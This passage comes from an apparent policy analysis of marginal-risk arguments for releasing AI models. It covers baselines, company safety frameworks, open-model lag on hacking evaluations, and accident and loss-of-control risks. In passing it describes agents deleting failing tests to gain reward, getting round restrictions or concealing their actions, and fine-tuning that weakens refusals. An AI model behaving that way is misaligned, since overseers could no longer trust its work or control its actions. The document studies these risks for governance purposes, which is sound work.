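Fine-tuning by outsiders makes accumulation harder to see, because it can raise the total between releases. In the invented example, an evaluator who looked only at the existing model as distributed would have reported that it added 4 units to the original 10. A second evaluator, using the like-for-like comparison, would report that the new model adds 5. These increases sum to 9 units, but expected harm has risen by 17. The other 8 units come from fine-tuning the existing model, which the first evaluator left out and the second treated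 as part of the baseline. Even a perfect like-for-like comparison for every new release would not fix this unless someone also reassessed the old models.

This arithmetic assumes that defences stay the same. If defenders reduced expected harm by about 5 percent between releases, the total would be almost unchanged after twelve releases. We therefore can't tell from a series of small marginal risks whether the total is rising or stable, so somebody has to measure it separately.

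### What a fixed baseline cannot do

A fixed pre-AI baseline shows how harm accumulates, but using it can mean blaming one developer for harm that developer cannot prevent. In the example, attackers can already cause 22 units of harm. Suppose a government set a ceiling of 20 and banned every release while the total was above it. The ban would cover small models that no attacker would want, and it would not remove the existing model from anybody's computer. A more sensible rule might allow a release while the total is above the ceiling only if a like-for-like comparison showed that the release added almost no harm. It would use the fixed baseline to decide how strict to be and the post-AI baseline to decide which releases to stop.

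A ceiling on total risk would also need someone to enforce it. One company that respects the ceiling may have little effect on the total if its competitors ignore it. Anthropic made this argument when it rewrote its policy in 2026. It had previously committed to reducing its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels, whatever other companies did. It now argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

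Anthropic's argument is much stronger when the competing model is already public, because the risk from that model will remain whatever a developer decides. It is weaker when a competitor is only planning a model, since an agreement or a law might still prevent its release. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as taking account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", so how much a company can excuse with this analysis depends heavily on which risks it treats as unavoidable.

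Chen and Alaga recommend that developers specify which baseline they use, share more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. They do not ask companies to give up post-AI baselines. A developer could easily follow the first recommendation by publishing both figures, 5 and 17 in the example. Readers could then see that the release adds little compared with existing models, and that the existing models have already added a great deal.

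For harms that were common before AI, such as fraud, the fixed baseline can be estimated from historical records. The estimate will become harder to make as AI spreads. An attacker without AI in 2026 faces defenders who use it, so an evaluator must decide whether "a world without modern AI" means removing AI from both sides. Removing it only from attackers would understate the original level of harm and overstate AI's contribution. The evaluator should state the baseline's date and which defences it includes.

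### What company policies compare with

Safety engineers in other industries usually start from the risk of their own system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that they separate inherent risk, which exists before any protective measures, from residual risk, which remains afterwards. AI companies increasingly use marginal risk instead, and they measure it against different baselines. Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of them referred explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors.

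OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a capability is dangerous and a moving one to decide what to do about it. Its High threshold in biology uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline, so other companies' models do not affect it. But if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

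Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. But it offers less support for open release than critics might fear. Users can remove the safeguards from published weights, so OpenAI would struggle to show that its own open model was better protected than a rival's. The clause makes more sense for a model that OpenAI keeps on its own servers.

OpenAI's framework also covers later training more directly than the other companies' marginal-risk clauses do. OpenAI says its evaluators should approximate what an attacker could get from a model, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". It treats any single test as a lower bound, because methods improve. Its worst-case test of gpt-oss applied this approach. But the framework has no matching instruction to fine-tune competitors' models. An evaluator could follow it exactly, fine-tune only OpenAI's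 model, and get the equivalent of 13 in the example.

It also has a separate category for agency, Long-range Autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. In 2025 this was a research category with no threshold of its own. It triggered an extra report on misalignment only when a model already had High or Critical capabilities in another area. An evaluator might therefore miss a base model that is below those levels but could easily become an agent, unless the fine-tuning in the tests included long tasks.

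These rules may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. A separate governance framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, explains how the company meets new legal requirements and keeps the older framework as its foundation.

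Anthropic has moved further towards comparison with competitors. Its first policy, in 2023, said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" created by a reckless competitor, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that, alongside these exceptions, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that approach with plans for itself and separate recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other developers do not.

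In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, an Anthropic employee notes that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This makes the change less surprising, but it does not address the worry about accumulation, because the earlier exceptions also depended on competitors' behaviour.

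The version that took effect in July 2026 puts some limits on marginal reasoning. In its regular risk reports, Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat after its protections. It must also acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total. If the company considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must describe how its models and protections compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. In that case, it must also describe the benefits it expects and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Where marginal risk plays a major role, the report needs approval from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body within Anthropic's governance.

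Anthropic's comparisons with competitors can raise its standards as well as lower them. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to delaying development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it commits to matching or exceeding their overall level of protection. These commitments are closer to the minimum standard in European transport than to OpenAI's clause, though Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply.

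Anthropic's recommendations for its more severe thresholds cover harm from stolen or modified weights, which brings later training into the analysis. But when a company keeps its weights private, outsiders would have to steal them before modifying them. The policy has no procedure for estimating what the public could build from a deliberate release, and its section on marginal risk does not require Anthropic to fine-tune competitors' models.

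For the other four companies, the table uses the wording that Williams and colleagues collected in October 2025. They quote Meta's original framework from February 2025, although Meta had issued version 1.1 by October, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

| Company and policy date | What it compares a model with | Fine-tuning by outsiders |
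|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tools of 2021 for biological danger; competitors' models and safeguards for adjustments | Included in tests of its own model before a weight release; no rule for competitors' models |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Best AI of 2023 for one threshold; competitors' models for marginal risk | Covers modified or stolen weights; no rule for competitors' models |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security | Not mentioned in the clause |
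| Meta, February 2025 | A world without "this particular model" | Not mentioned in the clause |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Not mentioned in the clause |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Not mentioned in the clause |

Google DeepMind's clause concerns how well the company protects its weights from theft. The company may adjust its recommended security level if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Comparing against public models makes sense in principle, since a thief gains little from stealing what is freely available. But a thief who planned to train the stolen model as an agent would care about its potential after training,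 which could be much greater than that of a public model with the same scores.

Meta sets the most demanding test for calling a model dangerous. A model reaches the critical threshold only if it "uniquely" enables a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. If two companies publish equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model is uniquely enabling, because attackers could use the other, even though both companies contributed to making the world more dangerous. The clause is also ambiguous about derivatives. On one reading, Meta's original model enables whatever an agent trained from its weights does, because the agent could not exist without them. On a narrower reading, the agent is a different model.

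Microsoft's wording is closest to an ordinary post-AI baseline because it explicitly includes currently available open-weight models. The word "currently" means the baseline changes with each release, and an evaluator still has to decide whether to compare against those models as downloaded or after further training. Amazon's baseline is vaguer. Its mention of internet search suggests a world without AI assistance, but "existing tools" could also include other companies' models.

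### The European code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its Measure 4.1, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the Code set a clear, measurable threshold of acceptable risk for each serious risk they have identified, and explain how these thresholds guide their decisions. The thresholds concern how much risk is tolerable, whereas a marginal clause focuses on how much risk a company adds. However, they apply to each company's own decisions and do not by themselves cap the combined risk from all companies.

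Comparison with other models appears in the Code's security commitment, which covers measures such as protecting weights from theft. According to Williams and colleagues, this commitment appears to allow companies to assess security risks relative to open models, but it is less clear whether they may do the same for safety risks. Safety risks fall under a separate commitment and include the harm people might do with a model they are allowed to use. A company that wants to publish weights would need the comparison for safety risks, because publication makes protection against theft pointless.

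Williams and colleagues don't describe a rule for how much training an open model should receive before the comparison. A company hoping to justify weaker security would have a reason to tune the open model but not its own. In the invented example, it would compare 13 for its own model with 22 for the open one and conclude that its model added nothing, even though a thief who tuned the stolen model with the same training budget could raise expected harm to 27.

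## Whether comparable open models would be available anyway

Withholding a model delays attackers only until someone else publishes one that is equally useful to them. Counterfactual availability is whether, and how soon, people would have an equivalent model if the developer did not release its own. The third premise of the marginal-risk argument is that they already have one or soon would. Whether that is true depends on what counts as equivalent and how long the wait would be.

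### What "comparable" has to mean

When outsiders can train a model further, two models are comparable only if they have equal benchmark scores and the same people, with the same money and time, could turn either one into an equally capable agent.

Benchmark scores can mislead even about finished models, because two models that match on one test may differ widely on another. In July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its overall capability level with GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. GLM-5.2 also roughly matched the newer closed model Claude Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 91.4 percent to Opus 4.8's 90.9. But it scored only 41.7 to Opus 4.8's 60.7 on PortBench, where a model has to rewrite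 a command-line tool in another programming language. CAISI built PortBench itself and keeps it private, so developers are unlikely to have trained on it.

PortBench still measures what a model can do now, not what it could do after more training. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 and launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the newer model is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, Kimi K3 scored 55.95 percent and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 percent. A rival that equalled Kimi K3 in July might have gained more or less than Kimi K3 did from the same training.

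A low score can also be deliberate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (code that uses a software flaw to attack a system) before publishing the weights. Retraining might quickly restore that ability, and the published score would then understate how useful the weights are to an attacker.

To test directly whether open models are comparable, evaluators would need to apply the same reinforcement learning to several of them and compare the resulting agents. Evaluators mostly test models as their developers released them, so the evidence on how quickly comparable models appear is indirect.

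### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. In July 2026, it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in two ways.

First, it gave them 70 short tasks in areas such as web security and cryptography. Eighteen were within reach of someone technical but new to security, such as a data analyst, and eight required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months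 earlier.

AISI then had the models attack simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

The longer lag on the longer task might mean that open models are further behind in agency than in knowledge. However, AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because the institute has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model may also stall either because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it fails to keep a long plan going. Later training on ordinary long projects might fix a lack of persistence, but a missing hacking skill would probably require hacking exercises.

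AISI made no special effort, such as tuning, to get the best performance from the open models, and says its set-up probably underestimates them slightly. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they were easier to attack than well-defended real ones. The results are therefore a poor guide to success in a real attack, although this limitation affects open and closed models alike.

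Kimi K3 soon did better than GLM-5.2. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. The test uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the leading US models did so on an average of 20 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading US models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, whereas the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model meant they could run only a few tests.

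By December, the best open model performed about as well as the closed models of June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 appeared, and AISI concludes that the gap has stayed broadly the same since July. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

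Measures of general ability usually show a shorter lag. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI used an index of many benchmarks to put the average lag since January at four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first equalled an open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. By this method K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights appeared and 93 days behind by 3 December, because a published model falls further behind each day. For hacking alone, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models in October, though they warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

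| Evaluator and date | Open model | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks on networks | Almost 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
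| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 months at release |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated attacks on networks | About 5 months |

Fewer evaluators have measured the lag in biology. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. All these lags are measured from the release of a closed model, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

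### From one open model to the next

The effect of withholding an open model depends on how soon another developer would release a comparable one, which none of these lags measures. Suppose a closed model gains some ability in January, one developer publishes an equally able open model in May, and another does so in June. The open models lag by four months, but if the first developer had held back, people would have waited only one month longer. The replacement has to come from another developer because a developer that withholds one model may well withhold its successor.

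Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July. Kimi K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2 on both hacking tests that AISI and CAISI ran. If Moonshot kept to its schedule, and would have done so without GLM-5.2, withholding GLM-5.2 would have delayed downloadable models with that level of hacking ability by about six weeks.

The wait is sometimes longer. In Epoch AI's data, a Qwen model that Alibaba published in July 2025 scored 145.8 on the general index. The next open model to beat it was DeepSeek-V3.2, 129 days later, and Kimi K2.5 beat DeepSeek-V3.2 57 days after that. But Kimi K2 Thinking had come within a quarter of a point of the Qwen model after 104 days, which could reasonably count as a match because the scores have margins of error of several points. For recent releases, the wait may not be over. On 3 December, 29 days after Moonshot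 published K3.1 Pro's weights, that model still led all open models on the index that Raschka uses.

These gaps may be underestimates for people who want to retrain a model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.3, which has the same base as GLM-5.2. Someone who rents Kimi K3 from a hosting company may hardly notice the difference in size. But a small team that could afford to train GLM-5.2 might be unable to train Kimi K3, so the better model would not replace GLM-5.2 for that team.

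The leading open models also come mostly from a few Chinese companies, so one government could stop several replacements at once. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that Beijing certainly has the power to stop Chinese companies from publishing weights but has not yet settled how to balance openness against control. Webster thinks rising cyber threats to Chinese interests could change Beijing's approach. In early December, the leading US open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, compared with 93 for K3.1 Pro. Without Chinese releases, people would have had to use a model about three months further behind.

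### A release as a change of date

If an equivalent model would have arrived anyway, a release changes when people get the capability rather than whether they get it. If the equivalent would have come five months later, the release adds five months of exposure. Let D be the time until an equivalent appears without the release, and T the period the assessment covers. The expected added exposure is

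E[min(D, T)] = ∫₀ᵀ P(D > t) dt.

Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that an equivalent arrives in 5 months and a 30 percent chance that none arrives within a 24-month horizon. The expected exposure is then

0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 24 = 10.7 months.

The expected delay is more than twice the most likely delay. About two thirds of it comes from the possibility that no equivalent model arrives, so a developer who reports only the typical gap between open models leaves out most of the expected effect. The expected delay also depends on the time horizon, and the same probabilities give 14.3 months over a 36-month horizon.

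An evaluator can estimate the added harm by multiplying the months of exposure by the extra harm the model allows per month. A release that adds 5 units of harm a year in a like-for-like comparison would add about 2.1 units over 5 months, or 4.5 over 10.7 months. This assumes that harm accrues at a steady rate. If attackers do most of their damage in the first weeks, before defenders adapt, releasing a model even slightly early can cause much of the harm that would occur if no comparable model ever followed.

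The date that matters for agency is when somebody has a working agent, which may be well after the weights appear. Suppose a team needs four months to prepare training tasks and one month to train. If a developer publishes weights today, the team has its agent in month 5. If an equivalent model appears only in month 5, the team can prepare the tasks while it waits and have its agent in month 6. Publishing today therefore makes the weights available five months earlier but the agent only one month earlier. If the tasks already exist, the team has its agent in month 1 instead of month 6, which is five months earlier. As public collections of tasks grow, it becomes more common for the tasks to exist already.

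Supporters of open release can argue that even an alarming release does limited damage if it only changes when a capability becomes openly available. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) considers what would have happened if Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with exceptional hacking ability, had become open-weight in April 2026. He thinks security incidents would have clearly risen, but that the rise would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change". His main evidence is that Z.ai later published GLM-5.3, which he considers similarly capable, and that little had visibly changed more than a month afterwards.

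Lambert admitted to being nervous about his view after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws in October, though he largely stood by it. The evidence from GLM-5.3 was already weak, because the model appeared four months after Mythos Preview and scored somewhat lower on Epoch AI's hacking index (160 against 165). Defenders would not have had those months to react if Mythos Preview had been open from the start.

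### The preparation window

The preparation window is the time between a capability's first appearance in closed models and its appearance in open-weight ones. Defenders with access to the closed models can use this time to fix weaknesses before everyone can download the same capability without safeguards. The lag figures are estimates of how long the window lasts.

A single developer that withholds its model can lengthen the window only until the next comparable open model is released. If an ability appears in closed models in January and two developers plan to release comparable open models in June and July, the window lasts about five months, or six if the first developer withholds its model. The extra month may matter a great deal if an important repair takes five and a half months, but not if defenders can finish it in two.

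The lag between model releases can overstate how long defenders have before a well-resourced team can start work on a comparable model. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks about five months after Mythos 5 appeared, but it was made by training Kimi K3 further, and Moonshot had planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within two months of Mythos 5's release. Once those weights were available, another company with similar resources could have begun the same kind of training. It would have needed a great deal of computing power, and even Moonshot took about three months to get from announcing Kimi K3 to announcing K3.1 Pro.

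The window also keeps moving to more serious capabilities. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their hacking safeguards switched off, both closed models broke into it in every run they completed. If the four-to-seven-month lag holds, open-weight models will be able to do the same in the first half of 2027.

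AISI warned in July that its results could not show whether open models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that closed models had made that spring. By December, the open model K3.1 Pro had matched a closed model from after that jump. Open models may not catch up as quickly next time, but defenders would be unwise to plan on having longer.

### Can attackers switch from one model to another?

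An equivalent model removes the marginal risk of a release only if attackers would use it instead. Williams and colleagues set three conditions for this: attackers must know about the rival model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. These conditions also apply to publishing weights. The researchers consider even the first two questionable, and agentic training affects all three.

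Attackers may not know which model is most useful to them. Williams and colleagues suggest that some will choose a well-known model over a more capable one. Derivative models require more knowledge, since an attacker has to find out that someone has trained a dangerous agent, or recognize that an ordinary-looking model could be trained into a good one. A famous release can therefore add risk by attracting people who would fine-tune it, even if an obscure model has the same potential. Published government tests may reduce this effect by showing which open model is best at hacking.

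Someone who runs an agent through a standard software loop can often switch to a different model with few changes. Someone who has retrained a model can reuse much of the work, including the tasks and the training software, but not the changes to the weights. At INTELLECT-3's scale, repeating the whole training programme would cost roughly $2 million in computing. People face this extra cost if they have already trained one model and want to switch to another. If the first model had never existed, they could have spent the money on the second from the start, provided they had the hardware for it.

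Agents are especially likely to fail the third condition, partly because a cheap model can do the routine steps of a task that a stronger one has planned. In AISI's July tests, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Developers can also use one model's output to train another, as Prime Intellect did when it trained a model from Z.ai on text generated by DeepSeek's R1. Two models with similar leaderboard scores may have different strengths, and the second release adds risk because the first exists if someone could train one on records of the other's successful work.

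### Whether one release speeds the next

The calculation of added exposure treats the next model's arrival date as unaffected by the release, but a release can make the next model arrive sooner. Suppose an equivalent appears five months after a release but would have taken eight months if nobody could have learned from the first model. The release then added eight months of exposure, even though the two models came out only five months apart. Gaps between past releases may therefore underestimate how much difference withholding would have made.

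Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's outputs. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of using outputs from Anthropic's closed model Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 did much better on general tests than on hacking. Anthropic's filters block answers to advanced hacking requests, so a dataset made from its models' answers would contain few of them. The test results do not prove the accusation, since Moonshot may have trained less on hacking. But if the explanation is right, publishing the weights of a model that is good at hacking would help other developers more than selling access to it, because they could collect the outputs that a provider would block.

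Companies also copy each other's decisions to release models openly. Webster writes that other Chinese start-ups saw from the attention DeepSeek won with R1 in January 2025 how open release could help them attract investors and staff. They also had other reasons, including a chip shortage that makes it hard to serve many customers directly. Some of the later releases probably would not have happened without R1, but nobody can say how many.

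Withholding a model can also speed up a rival's release. If customers want a downloadable model and the leading developer stops offering one, another company has more reason to offer its own. An evaluator who claims that a release made no difference should say which of these effects they expect and why, because a history of frequent releases is consistent both with developers acting independently and with developers prompting each other to release.

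### Two releases on the same day

Suppose two developers publish equivalent models on the same day, and either model raises the harm attackers can cause from 22 units a year to 27. Under a "but-for" test, an action causes harm only if the harm would not have occurred without it. If either developer had withheld its model, attackers would have used the other one, and harm would still be 27. Each developer can therefore correctly report a marginal risk of zero, even though harm would have stayed at 22 if neither had published. Dividing the 5-unit increase equally assigns 2.5 units to each developer, which may be a fair way to share the blame, but neither could have prevented that much harm alone.

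The asbestos example from Williams and colleagues has the same structure but a higher threshold. Exposure at any two of the five mines causes cancer, so if only three protect the worker, the other two are still enough to cause it. The worker benefits only if at least four mines provide protection.

Courts that hold every operator liable in such cases set the but-for test aside. Williams and colleagues think an AI company's position may be especially weak if it recognised a risk and protected against it, then reduced the protection because a competitor had less. The company could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. They leave a full legal analysis to others.

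Open weights can be harder to control than the mines in the asbestos case. If five developers have equivalent models and an attacker needs only one, all five have to hold back to prevent the harm. If the attack requires two models with different strengths, only four need to hold back, as in the asbestos case.

A developer can reply that it can decide only for itself. Google DeepMind makes a similar point in its safety framework about certain safeguards, which it expects to reduce society's risk "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". The reply is largely correct when an equivalent model is already public and attackers can easily use it instead. Withholding the new model would then deprive users of some benefit and prevent almost no harm.

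The reply is weaker while the other developer is still deciding. If there is a 90 percent chance that the other developer will publish regardless, withholding prevents an average of 0.5 units of harm a year, which may or may not justify the lost benefits. But the other developer may be making the same estimate. If each publishes because it expects the other to, both predictions come true, but they might both have withheld if they had expected restraint. Either could offer to withhold its model for as long as the other does the same, and would lose little if the other refused. A government with authority over both could prevent the full 5 units, so the third premise can be true for each developer but false for the government.

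## Harms that need no malicious user

The fourth premise of the marginal-risk argument is that the assessment counts the harms that matter. Comparable models reduce the marginal risk of misuse because attackers who already have one adequate tool may gain little from a second. But some harms involve no attacker. Kapoor and colleagues begin their 2024 framework by identifying who would carry out a threat, and they exclude AI takeover in a footnote. This approach misses fairly few harms when a model only answers questions, since a person usually reads the answer before anything happens. A long-horizon agent, however, may work unsupervised for hours and can do damage that nobody intended.

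Some harms that need no malicious user are accidents. For example, a user in a hurry might give an agent access to the whole system and tell it to free up disk space, and the agent might delete the only backup. Others are losses of control, in which the agent acts against its operators' wishes, such as by getting round a restriction or concealing what it has done. An agent that breaks a rule to finish its task could count as either an accident or a loss of control.

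### Why accidents add up

The risk of misuse depends largely on the most dangerous model available, but accidents can happen with every model that people run, so an evaluator has to add them up:

A = Σ nᵢ · rᵢ · hᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of tasks people give to model i in a year, rᵢ is the chance of a serious accident per task, and hᵢ is the average harm when one happens. The marginal accident risk of a release is A with the release minus A without it. Williams and colleagues expect accident risks to grow with the number of people exposed. Their examples are chatbots that give bad health advice or worsen a user's mental illness, but the reasoning applies equally to agents.

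A release can still reduce accidents if users switch to it from a less safe model. Suppose people give an existing open model 10 million long tasks a year and have 2 serious accidents per million tasks, or 20 in all. A developer then publishes a safer model with 1.5 accidents per million. If 4 million of the tasks move to it, the total falls to 18. But if the new model also attracts 3 million tasks that nobody would otherwise have given to an agent, the total rises to 22.5, which is 2.5 more than before the release.

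Even that figure depends on the baseline. If people would otherwise have done those 3 million tasks themselves and had 3 accidents, the release prevents half an accident overall. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much more work agents do because of a release, and who did that work before. Open weights probably add a good deal, because people can run them privately and without a subscription.

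Accidents also become more likely as tasks get longer. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident, a task of 10 actions has a 0.1 percent chance of causing one, and a task of 500 actions has a 4.9 percent chance. Reinforcement fine-tuning may make each action safer, since it seems to help agents recover from mistakes. But if it halves the chance of an accident per action and users respond by handing over tasks ten times as long, the chance of an accident per task rises about fivefold.

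### Two models at 1 percent each

Loss of control can be a single catastrophe, so the probability of at least one event matters as well as the number of events. Williams and colleagues suggest that if one risky model has a 1 percent chance of causing such an event, a second could double the probability. When the two models fail independently, the exact figure is

1 − 0.99² = 1.99 percent.

If one shared cause would make both models fail, and nothing else would, the probability stays at 1 percent. If half of each model's risk comes from a shared cause, the probability is about 1.5 percent. The second release therefore adds between 0 and 0.99 percentage points.

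Models trained by outsiders are likely to share some causes of failure, because many start from the same few base models and trainers can download the same task environments. If a popular environment has a flaw in its scoring, dozens of agents may learn to exploit it. However, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open-weight models, using 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could behave very differently. This suggests that their failures would not all coincide, although the study did not test whether models fail together.

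A shared cause is a weaker defence of the second release than it appears, because each model adds 0.01 to the expected number of events, for a total of 0.02, whether or not the causes are shared. If society can recover from an event, a second one does further harm, and two at once may be harder to handle than two a year apart. The second model adds no harm only if the first would already have done all the possible damage.

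Williams and colleagues worry that escaped models might amplify each other's bad behaviour or exchange code and strategies. If they did, even the figure for independent failures would be too low.

The added risk looks smaller when the existing risk is already large, as in the earlier example of three developers who each had an independent 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose instead that each has an independent 80 percent chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone. The first developer to build one determines the outcome, and there is a 10 percent chance that its system is safe enough. With n developers, the probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ). The table compares this with developers who each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

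| Number of developers | Total risk, large-risk example | Added by the last developer | Total risk at 1% each | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points | 1% | 1 point |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points | 1.99% | 0.99 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points | 2.97% | 0.98 points |

In the large-risk example, the third developer's system makes a difference only if neither of the others builds one, which has a 4 percent chance. The third developer can correctly report a marginal risk of 2.88 percentage points even though its project would have a 72 percent chance of killing everyone if it were the only one. When the risks are small, each developer adds almost as much risk as its project would pose alone.

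### When someone else does the training

A developer can test its model for unwanted behaviour, but a third party that fine-tunes the model may change how it behaves without meaning to. In the online shop example, deleting a failing test earned as much reward as repairing the code. When Cursor's model developed unwanted behaviour in training, the company noticed and adjusted the rewards. A less careful company might notice only that its scores had improved, and release the agent.

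In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how ordinary agent training affects a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned three small open-weight models on harmless records of web browsing and coding, then gave them both ordinary and harmful tasks. The table gives the percentages before and after training.

| Model | Ordinary web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks refused | Harmful coding tasks completed | Harmful coding tasks refused |
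|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 → 22 | 24 → 62 | 32 → 8 | 43 → 66 | 15 → 3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5 → 17 | 27 → 54 | 3 → 5 | 63 → 72 | 14 → 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 → 7 | 14 → 57 | 3 → 13 | 58 → 86 | 6 → 3 |

All three models completed more harmful tasks after training that contained nothing harmful. Part of the increase came from greater competence, though Hahm and colleagues treat it as a loss of safety. Before training, Qwen failed at about 83 percent of the harmful web tasks without refusing them. Training made it slightly more likely to refuse those tasks and much better at doing them. All three models did refuse less often in coding, as did Llama on the web.

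These tests still involve somebody asking for harm, but they matter here because a well-meaning trainer can weaken the original developer's safeguards without noticing. The same researchers partly remedied this by starting the agent's responses with automatically chosen phrases that encourage it to refuse harmful requests. The agents then refused far more often, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks, but a trainer has to know about the problem to apply the fix.

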